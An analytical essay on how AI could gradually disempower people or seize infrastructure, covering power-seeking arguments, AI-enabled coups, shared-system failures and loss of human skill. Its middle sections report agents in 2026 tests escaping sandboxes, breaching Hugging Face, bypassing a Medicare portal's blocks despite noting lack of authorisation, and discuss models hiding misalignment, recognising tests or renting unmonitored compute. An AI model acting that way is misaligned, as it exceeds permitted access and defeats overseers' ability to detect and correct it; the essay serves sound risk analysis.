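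The criticism is partly unfair, because the gradual scenarios do include resistance. Christiano expected popular campaigns for reform, and thought countries that slowed AI would fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but officials find they can't do it without a civil war. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

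But they mostly assume that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that this assumption needs an argument. China suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, even though it was competing with the United States in AI. Large American banks have restricted outside agents, although some customers want to use them. In both cases, institutions slowed the spread of AI without collapsing or immediately losing to a rival.

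Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed either. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. He gives good reasons to expect a more uneven path, but does not predict when people would regain control.

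### Would people still own the companies?

Another objection is that people would still own the companies, so profits from AI would belong to them even if nobody needed their work. Paying owners would not have to make a company uncompetitive. Suppose some companies pay 5% of their profits to their owners and reinvest the rest, while their rivals reinvest everything and earn the same return. By the time the rivals have grown a hundredfold, the companies that pay their owners will have grown about 79-fold (100^0.95). They would be somewhat smaller than their rivals but still large, and their owners would be much richer. Companies that paid out half their profits would have grown only tenfold.

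This weakens the claim that competition would leave nothing for people. But most people own few shares. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own most of them. Someone with no savings would depend on a government that taxed the owners, which brings back the problem of a state that does not need its citizens.

Owners can also lose power without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute. Christiano's investors have a different problem, because they can't tell whether the companies they own are doing what the investors want.

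### Would votes still count?

People would also keep the right to vote, which can protect those whose work nobody needs. Democratic governments are often reluctant to cut pensions, for example, even though pensioners have largely stopped working. But pensioners live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway has remained a democracy while earning large sums from oil for decades, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers. Neither case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody's work.

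Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters could replace the minister of transport, but the new minister would get advice from the same system. How serious a problem this is depends on whether the minister could check the advice with someone else. A government with its own engineers and more than one AI supplier would be much harder to mislead.

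### Would a loyal AI warn people?

If AI systems really served their users, they could warn them about the drift and help them stop it. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that partial human control would be unstable for this reason, and he expected people to end up with either nearly full control or almost none. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to largely undo earlier harms such as social media manipulation. If they could no longer do this, they would soon lose nearly all control.

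Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay described what he thought was a likely way of failing. AI systems would avoid obvious harm, such as killing people, and produce results that looked good on video, but the facts needed to understand what was wrong would be too complicated for people to follow. He accepted that the period of drift might be short.

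A warning might not help the manager of a freight firm, even if she fully understood it. Her AI could tell her that all the firms would soon be unable to turn back, but she would still lose money if she alone refused to hand over contracts. The warning would be more useful to a government, which can make rules for every firm. Competition between countries could then create the same problem on a larger scale, but far fewer governments than firms would have to agree. The objection therefore gives some reason to think that societies could avoid a trap that individual firms could not.

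### What would count as evidence

Labour's share of national income is an obvious measure. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Some official statistics show a lower share that has declined since about 2000, long before firms could use today's AI. A further fall would therefore support the argument only if it lasted and was largest in the industries that used the most AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital, so that they can see what is replacing workers.

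A second sign would be firms that keep people in charge losing business to firms that do not. This has not happened yet on a large scale. In Andon Labs' tests, AI agents still ran small businesses worse than a skilled person might, and only a minority of respondents to McKinsey's survey said AI had contributed anything to profit. But AI already has an advantage in narrower tasks, and firms could hand those over one by one, as in the freight example.

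*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. It also argues that following an AI's advice does not necessarily disempower people. A dispatcher who usually accepts good suggestions may have as much control as before, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that people are losing control.

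Decisions that no person can explain would be more worrying, especially if they affected who received medicine or credit. So far, investigators have explained the main failures in these sectors. American regulators traced the causes of the flash crash and Knight Capital's losses in detail. Dou and colleagues also explained why their trading programs had learned to hold back. There is still no detailed public explanation of the Wuhan stoppage, but Baidu and the government may have one they have not published.

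The clearest sign of a gradual loss of control would be an authority that found a serious fault in an AI system but left it running because switching it off would do more harm. Officials in Wuhan were willing to close Baidu's service, which is evidence against the argument. Waymo responded to the San Francisco blackout partly by removing human checks that had caused delays. This supports the argument only a little, because Waymo could restore them.

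Any loss of influence might be hard to measure while it was happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, at least for military AI, and that people might not notice they were losing influence until they had already given up authority. Without a definition, the argument is also hard to disprove, because it could fit either growing wealth (as relative disempowerment) or growing poverty (as absolute disempowerment). Researchers could make it testable by choosing an industry that uses a lot of AI and measuring every few years how much time and money people would need to replace its main system. A steady rise in both would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, even if everyone was getting richer. Ten years of heavy use without a rise would be evidence against it.

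## Could an AI, or a few people using one, seize these systems?

In the freight example, the firms lost the ability to turn back even though nobody was trying to take it from them. To seize these systems deliberately, an AI or a few people using one would need a reason to take control and the means to keep it.

### Why an AI might seek power

The main argument for expecting an AI to seize these systems is that power would help it achieve almost any goal, including goals that have nothing to do with power. An agent whose goal is to deliver medicines can deliver more with more lorries, money and computers, and it can deliver nothing once somebody switches it off. The same is true of an agent that designs bridges or trades shares. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping its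 goal unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals would converge on the same means.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith built a six-step argument on this idea. He distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary harm with the example of an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns. If a flaw in its goal makes it cut off power to one town during certain storms, people may suffer, but engineers can correct the fault. The AI is seeking power if it also breaks into other computers to help it plan, or resists when the engineers try to take the grid away from it.

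The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as strategy, engineering or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith estimated how likely each step of the argument was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier steps were true.

| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
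| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5% |

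In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls these numbers unstable and subjective, and admits that the people he discusses them with most are unusually worried about the subject. The overall estimate is for the permanent defeat of all humanity, but an AI could seize one country's payment system without achieving that. The 14% after the fourth step is therefore a closer guide to the danger for banks or railways, although it includes other kinds of damage.

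The argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent would pursue its goal single-mindedly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the assumption that AI models must have one narrow goal that they put above everything else. Critics reply that single-mindedness is a conclusion, not an assumption, because training that rewards results favours agents that do whatever gets results. In a small experiment that supports them, OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The programs learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. But controlling blocks and ramps is much simpler than controlling a country's roads, and it is unclear how much the programs planned.

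An agent's incentive to stay in operation also depends on whether its goal has an end point. An instruction to "keep the hospitals supplied" has none, but an agent that plans one day's deliveries and then stops has little to gain from still running a week later, which is part of the appeal of Drexler's bounded services.

### What control of these systems would offer

Payment systems could give an AI money to rent computers and hire people, while lorries and warehouses could supply it with chips and spare parts. All four sectors would also give it leverage over people, because it could threaten to stop insulin deliveries or wage payments. It might not have to make the threat, because officials would hesitate to shut it down if they knew how many patients would suffer.

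Carlsmith expects an AI to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human workers. Someone who takes over a bus company's computers can't move the buses if the drivers refuse, but a driverless fleet normally goes where its dispatch system sends it. The potential gain from a seizure therefore grows as people hand over more work to automated systems, even if AI models do not improve.

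People have already attacked infrastructure in this way. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours.

### Why a seizure would be difficult

An AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs, so it depends on the same systems it might disrupt. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Running a finished model is less fragile than training one, but someone still has to replace broken parts.

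John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the best current models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them. Such a model could not easily spread between office computers as a virus does. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes a similar argument from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. A botnet, or network of hijacked devices, usually costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents would need a model and a lot of computing power, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

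This objection shows that an AI would harm itself by destroying the systems it relied on, but the AI could seize them and keep them running. It could stop deliveries to one city, for example, and leave the power stations alone. Crews who repaired the grid for hospitals would also be repairing it for the AI's data centres. People would find it harder to switch off those data centres if the same machines also handled payments and ambulance calls.

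Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of new technology, suggests that an AI could rent computers its developer does not control. The developer could then no longer unplug it. This is possible in principle, but the AI would need to find enough suitable hardware and keep paying for it without the hardware's owner asking who the customer was.

An AI would also need people to do physical work. It could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them, and many would not know whom they were working for. A lorry driver who gets his route from an app can't tell whether a manager approved it. But the more people an AI needed, the more likely one of them would be to notice something wrong. Building new chips would be especially hard to hide, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars. In 2026 the need for human workers is a strong obstacle to a lasting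 seizure, but it will weaken if robots learn to do repairs.

Another objection is that an AI already trusted to run a system has no need to attack it. An AI that sets a city's traffic signals, for example, already has the passwords, and the city pays for its electricity. This makes a sudden attack less likely, but the AI's goal and the city's could still conflict when engineers tried to change its settings or replace it. A misaligned AI that foresaw this might behave well for years, because if it resisted openly while people could still manage without it, they would correct it. Defences against outsiders would not help, since the city would already have given the AI access. The engineers would do better to practise taking back control and check that the AI gives it up.

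An AI would also face opposition from people with AI systems of their own. Carlsmith expects defences to improve along with the attackers, and he thinks large-scale attempts to take power could well fail. A model that is much better than any hacker of 2026 might still fail to get past the security software of 2035.

### Three breaches in 2026

In 2023 the evidence was mostly theoretical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power in ways its designers did not want. By the end of 2026, companies had disclosed several cases in which their agents entered other organisations' computers without permission.

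The Hugging Face breach happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and searched Hugging Face's servers for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of those servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The breach did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

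Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might be useful to the whole group. This is close to what Bostrom's argument predicts. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and continued. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to run Hugging Face. Many already had the answer they needed and kept going only because they wrongly believed the scoring program would reject it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

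Impossible tasks were part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that could report failure without penalty would have had less reason to break in elsewhere. The same would be true of an agent told to deliver medicine when every road was closed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 that the company reviewed, in which its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

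The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and read files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister,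 Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in discovering the breach was more worrying than the damage, because nobody can switch off an intruder they have not detected. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and staff there first noticed the email the next day. For nearly twelve weeks, the people responsible for the portal did not know that an agent had been inside. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by late July had not noticed its models either.

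No published account of these three cases describes an agent taking control of machinery, payments or patient care. But Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, calls the breaches of the two companies' tests near-misses for operators of critical infrastructure. He writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while those operators take months to discover an attack and recover. His warning is plausible, but he cites no test of an agent against the controls of a power station or a railway.

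### A warning or poor security?

In September 2026 Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment as the one behind the Hugging Face breach could have done catastrophic damage (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also calls the breach a "warning shot".

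Other experts blame the companies' security. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with very lax protection. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the breach negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this view, reporting that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it also told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

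These explanations are compatible. Lax security explains how the agents got out, but not why some of them continued after noting that they probably lacked permission. In the Medicare case, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. If the agents learned in training to act without permission, as Misra's remark suggests, better security would contain them without changing how they behave, and a hospital or a small haulier might not have better security.

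Amodei's forecast goes much further than the incidents do. He gave few details of how it would happen, but the forecast is easy to check because its deadline is September 2027. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and some of the security experts Sabin interviewed doubted that one swarm could control them all. But Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, and could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. An attack like that could disrupt hospitals and payments without taking over the internet.

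A year without incidents would not settle the question, however. In 2021 Carlsmith predicted that early agents might break out of test environments and that developers would respond by training them not to. He warned that this training could instead teach agents to avoid detection. If a developer penalises every lie it catches, a model may learn to tell only the lies that the developer can't catch. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result in OpenAI's later test of overreach could therefore mean that the model respects limits, or that it recognised a test. Investigators would need evidence from real work to tell which.

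### When the takers are people

People with an obedient AI could also seize these systems, and they would avoid several obstacles that an AI acting alone would face. They could own the data centres, hire repair crews and sign contracts. Some would already have legal authority over a railway or a central bank. It also takes no theory to explain why a person might want power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the fullest case that this is a serious danger. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, so it does not depend on what 2026 models can do.

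Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. An AI that did the soldiers' and officials' work and obeyed only the person at the top would remove that check.

Ordinary workers can also block an order by refusing it or exposing it. Suppose a president wants to stop food and medicine reaching a region that voted against him. The order has to pass through dispatchers, warehouse managers, bank staff and drivers. If it needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or warning a journalist, the chance that everyone complies and keeps quiet is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If AI does all but ten of those jobs, that chance rises to 82%.

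Real people do not decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and a frightened staff may all obey. A single refusal might not stop the order, but an early warning would give a court or a parliament time to act. If most of the staff had gone, there would be fewer chances for a refusal or a warning. Even narrow systems reduce those chances, because a robotaxi or a driverless lorry replaces a driver who might have turned round.

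Someone at an AI's developer could also train it to be secretly loyal to one person while it appeared to serve its customers. If a ministry, a bank and a hospital group all bought the same model, all three would have an AI with that secret loyalty. Ordinary testing might not reveal it, because the model could behave normally until that person needed it.

Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. If an internal model were far better at hacking or planning than anything available outside, a few employees could use it before anyone else had a defence. Amodei himself lists AI companies as a source of risk because of their data centres, expertise and influence over users, according to Axios' *Behind the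 Curtain* (2026).

A group would still have to get its AI into enough important positions, keep the plan secret and defeat rivals who also had AI. Even so, people using AI seem more likely to seize these systems for now than an AI acting on its own. The agents of 2026 could break into servers but had no plan to run anything, while people have planned coups for centuries. Making AI more obedient would reduce the risk from a misaligned agent but could increase the risk from the person giving the orders. The two risks can also combine if a president dismisses the staff and has nobody left to check whether the AI still obeys him. A misaligned AI could then take the country from him.

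Developers could restore part of the lost check by training AI to refuse unlawful orders. But an AI that decides which orders are lawful might also refuse a proper order to shut down. An order to stop every lorry to a city could be an attack on its people or the right response to a dangerous software fault, and it might look the same in both cases. An unsure human dispatcher could telephone a colleague at the depot. An AI would also need someone to ask, chosen by someone other than whoever gave the order.

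## If the AI failed, could people run these systems again?

A dispatcher who rightly stops every lorry because of a software fault still has to get medicine to pharmacies that evening. If the telephones work and he has a list of addresses, he might call the drivers and read the addresses out. His task is much harder if the same fault has also stopped the pharmacies' ordering systems and the banks.

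### How one fault reaches several sectors

The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan shared a component, and whole sectors can share one too. A hospital, a bank and a haulier might buy agents from three different firms, all built on the same AI model. An update that made the model misread dates would reach all three agents on the same day. Agents built on different models could still stop together if they ran in the same cloud company's data centres. A power cut or a failure of the payment network can also affect all four sectors.

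Suppose transport, financial markets, healthcare and distribution each run on a separate AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all four systems fail together on one day in 100 million (0.01⁴), or about once in 274,000 years. If all four also rely on one component that fails on 0.1% of days, they fail together on at least one day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

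| Arrangement | How often a given sector fails | How often all four fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate systems | 1% of days | 1 day in 100 million |
| Four separate systems that rely on one shared component | about 1.1% of days | about 1 day in 1,000 |
| One shared system that fails on 0.1% of days | 0.1% of days | 1 day in 1,000 |

Organisations would have good reason to share a system because, as the last row shows, each sector would fail only a tenth as often as it would with its own. Over 1,000 days, separate systems would cause about 40 failures, mostly on different days, while the shared system would cause four on a single day. Those four could still do more harm than the 40, because a hospital that runs short of a drug normally relies on a haulier and a wholesaler whose systems are working.

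Shared AI models can also make the same bad decision everywhere while they are still running. In a 2021 paper summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that society can be worse off when many organisations adopt one algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has, because their errors coincide. One remedy would be for organisations to use different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so using different models need not reduce accuracy.

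Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Exam questions are a rough guide to real work, and a misleading question could cause the same error in two models that have little in common. Still, a hospital that bought a second company's model to check the first would probably catch fewer errors than it hoped.

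Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is reasonable, because some applicants are weaker. But if lenders used models in the same way, a business that one bank had wrongly refused could be refused by most of the others too.

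Raghavan has since become less worried. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and correct. The argument about jobs also applies to a fixed number of hospital beds, but not to outages, because one fault can stop every dispatch system in a country. They suggest that combining several algorithms into one could preserve the benefits of variety, though they doubt whether this is practical. The combined system would still stop if its data centre lost power.

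Markets can undo some of the similarity in AI systems' choices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, language models chose carriers in a freight market where prices and capacity responded to their choices. The models converged on the same carriers at once, but the market's rules determined whether they kept choosing them. Customers may go elsewhere when a carrier fills up or raises its price, but they get no such signal when its software is about to fail.

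### CrowdStrike and the Iberian blackout

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

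That was less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them belonged to large organisations. Gulf News reports that the update grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals. Many computers could no longer start, so they could not download the fix and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines took longer than its rivals to recover because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with all the changes. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at about $500 million.

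In the Iberian blackout, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. An expert panel set up by Europe's grid operators found that the voltage had risen too high and that generators had disconnected, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. Many of these disconnections protected equipment, much as market makers' automatic pauses protected their firms during the flash crash.

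Trains stopped between stations, traffic lights went dark and card payments failed, so only people with cash could buy food. Hospitals switched to generators and postponed routine work. Mobile phone masts ran on batteries for a few hours before many of them failed. If a country's dispatchers had planned to work by phone when the automated system failed, they would have lost both the system and the phones that afternoon.

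Grid operators restored most of the electricity within about 16 hours. Engineers used power lines from France and Morocco, and some hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, to restart the rest of the grid in stages. They could do this because they had chosen the plants and written the procedure long before the blackout. AI caused neither this failure nor CrowdStrike's, but an AI that ran several sectors would be exposed to both kinds of failure.

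### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines all had outages within about a week. Federal officials and experts said the failures appeared unrelated, and there was no indication that AI was involved, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Many people had suspected a single cause, but independent failures sometimes bunch together by chance. Two of the failures have official explanations, and each shows how a fault can spread through a widely shared system.

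Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to the services. Planned maintenance had taken some capacity offline, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled all three. This time some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to others, and those stopped too.

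Microsoft had tested the servers under heavy load, but with older hardware and different traffic, so it missed the defect for more than three months. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the North American servers failed at the worst point and that repairing each one took five steps. A barrier that should have contained the fault also failed. Microsoft now plans to divide its network into smaller zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

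The outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some staff went back to paper records and some operations did not go ahead, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The British government said critical services kept running, as UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports. Both accounts can be true, because a hospital can keep its emergency department open by cancelling less urgent work.

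The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a remote site in Arkansas. The network soon received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at 8:15. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

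The official explanation is still preliminary. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through without knowing that a fibre-optic line was faulty, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy says in ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) that the contractor configured the router wrongly. In all three accounts, a flood of data overwhelmed the network.

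The contractor had already completed 68 such installations without trouble, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Even with that record, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. An AI model could likewise behave well in dozens of hospitals and then fail in one with an unusual network.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all of them landed safely. Some radio and radar channels still worked, and controllers had fewer aircraft to handle as the evening went on. Stopping is therefore a good fallback for air travel once the aircraft already flying have landed. A stock exchange can also close for a day, but a hospital ward or an insulin supplier has to keep working.

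### Ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is hard for people to take back work from a machine. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they did not know how to automate, which are often the hardest. People must also take over when the machine fails, usually in conditions it could not handle. They then need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice because the machine has been doing the job.

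Bainbridge, whose examples came from industrial plants, described several things that operators lose when they stop running a process by hand. Their physical skill fades, so someone who once adjusted a process smoothly starts to overcorrect. They are slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. They also lose track of the current situation. An operator who controls a plant by hand always has a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next, but someone who takes over suddenly has to build that picture while the plant is already in trouble.

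Asking people to watch the machine does not solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She also observed that the automated plants of her time still benefited from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and warned that the next generation would lack those skills. A city might therefore handle an emergency well soon after automating its traffic signals but badly twenty years later.

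In a severe example from June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which airline crews rarely practised. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

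Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was too risky. A simulator can only contain faults that somebody has thought of, so she advised teaching general problem-solving too. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

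A study of Polish doctors suggests that medical skills could fade within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that began using an AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. The clinics then used the AI for only some examinations, depending on the date.

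The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so beginners might respond differently.

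The researchers could not show that AI caused the fall, because they did not randomly assign doctors to work with it. The patients might have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, who studies medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics' workload had nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. In the AI-assisted examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI would probably have made up for more of it.

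The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill when a hospital adopts AI, but it is weak evidence of how much skill AI removes. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for a year, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. The testing should continue after the AI is withdrawn, because a loss of skill that reverses within two weeks is a much smaller problem than one that requires retraining.

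### Two recoveries without computers

Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies, shut down its systems on 21 February 2024 after a ransomware attack. It normally handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Hospital staff telephoned insurers, filled in paper forms and moved claims to other companies. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care and 94% said it had affected them financially.

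Most pharmacies could process claims again within a few weeks, but Change Healthcare did not finish restoring its claims service until November. The attack cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3.1 billion in 2024. UnitedHealth also lent about $9 billion to hospitals and doctors who were waiting for payment. Doctors still knew how to treat patients, but their practices could run out of money to pay staff, so the loans were as important to the recovery as the paper forms.

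An attack on United Natural Foods, an American grocery wholesaler, showed the same weakness in distribution. The company supplies more than 30,000 locations and is the main distributor for the supermarket chain Whole Foods. In early June 2025 it shut down parts of its network and shipped what it could manually, while some shops ran short of goods. It restored its main ordering and invoicing systems about three weeks later. The company estimated it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income.

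In both cases people kept some of the work going, but they had advantages that they might lack if a widely used AI failed. Hospitals could send claims through Change Healthcare's competitors, and shops could buy from other wholesalers, because the attacks had not reached them. Many of the staff also still knew how to do the work. If every wholesaler had relied on the same AI agent to decide what to send, its failure would have stopped them all, and their staff might never have planned a delivery.

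Restoring the old system might also bring back the fault. Leo Simonovich argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should regularly save copies of their systems in a known-safe condition. That would help after most attacks, but Microsoft's defect had been present for over three months, so a copy from the previous month would have contained it. An organisation replacing a misaligned AI would have a similar problem if it did not know when the misalignment began.

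### Can people catch the AI's mistakes?

Human supervision might prevent some of these failures, and laws in several places require it for important decisions. But people often approve wrong advice from a machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
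|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They might be more careful with real patients, but wrong suggestions were fairly common in this experiment, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. Penda's clinicians at first made the opposite mistake and ignored many valid warnings. A law that puts a person in charge of a decision therefore does not ensure that the person will improve it.

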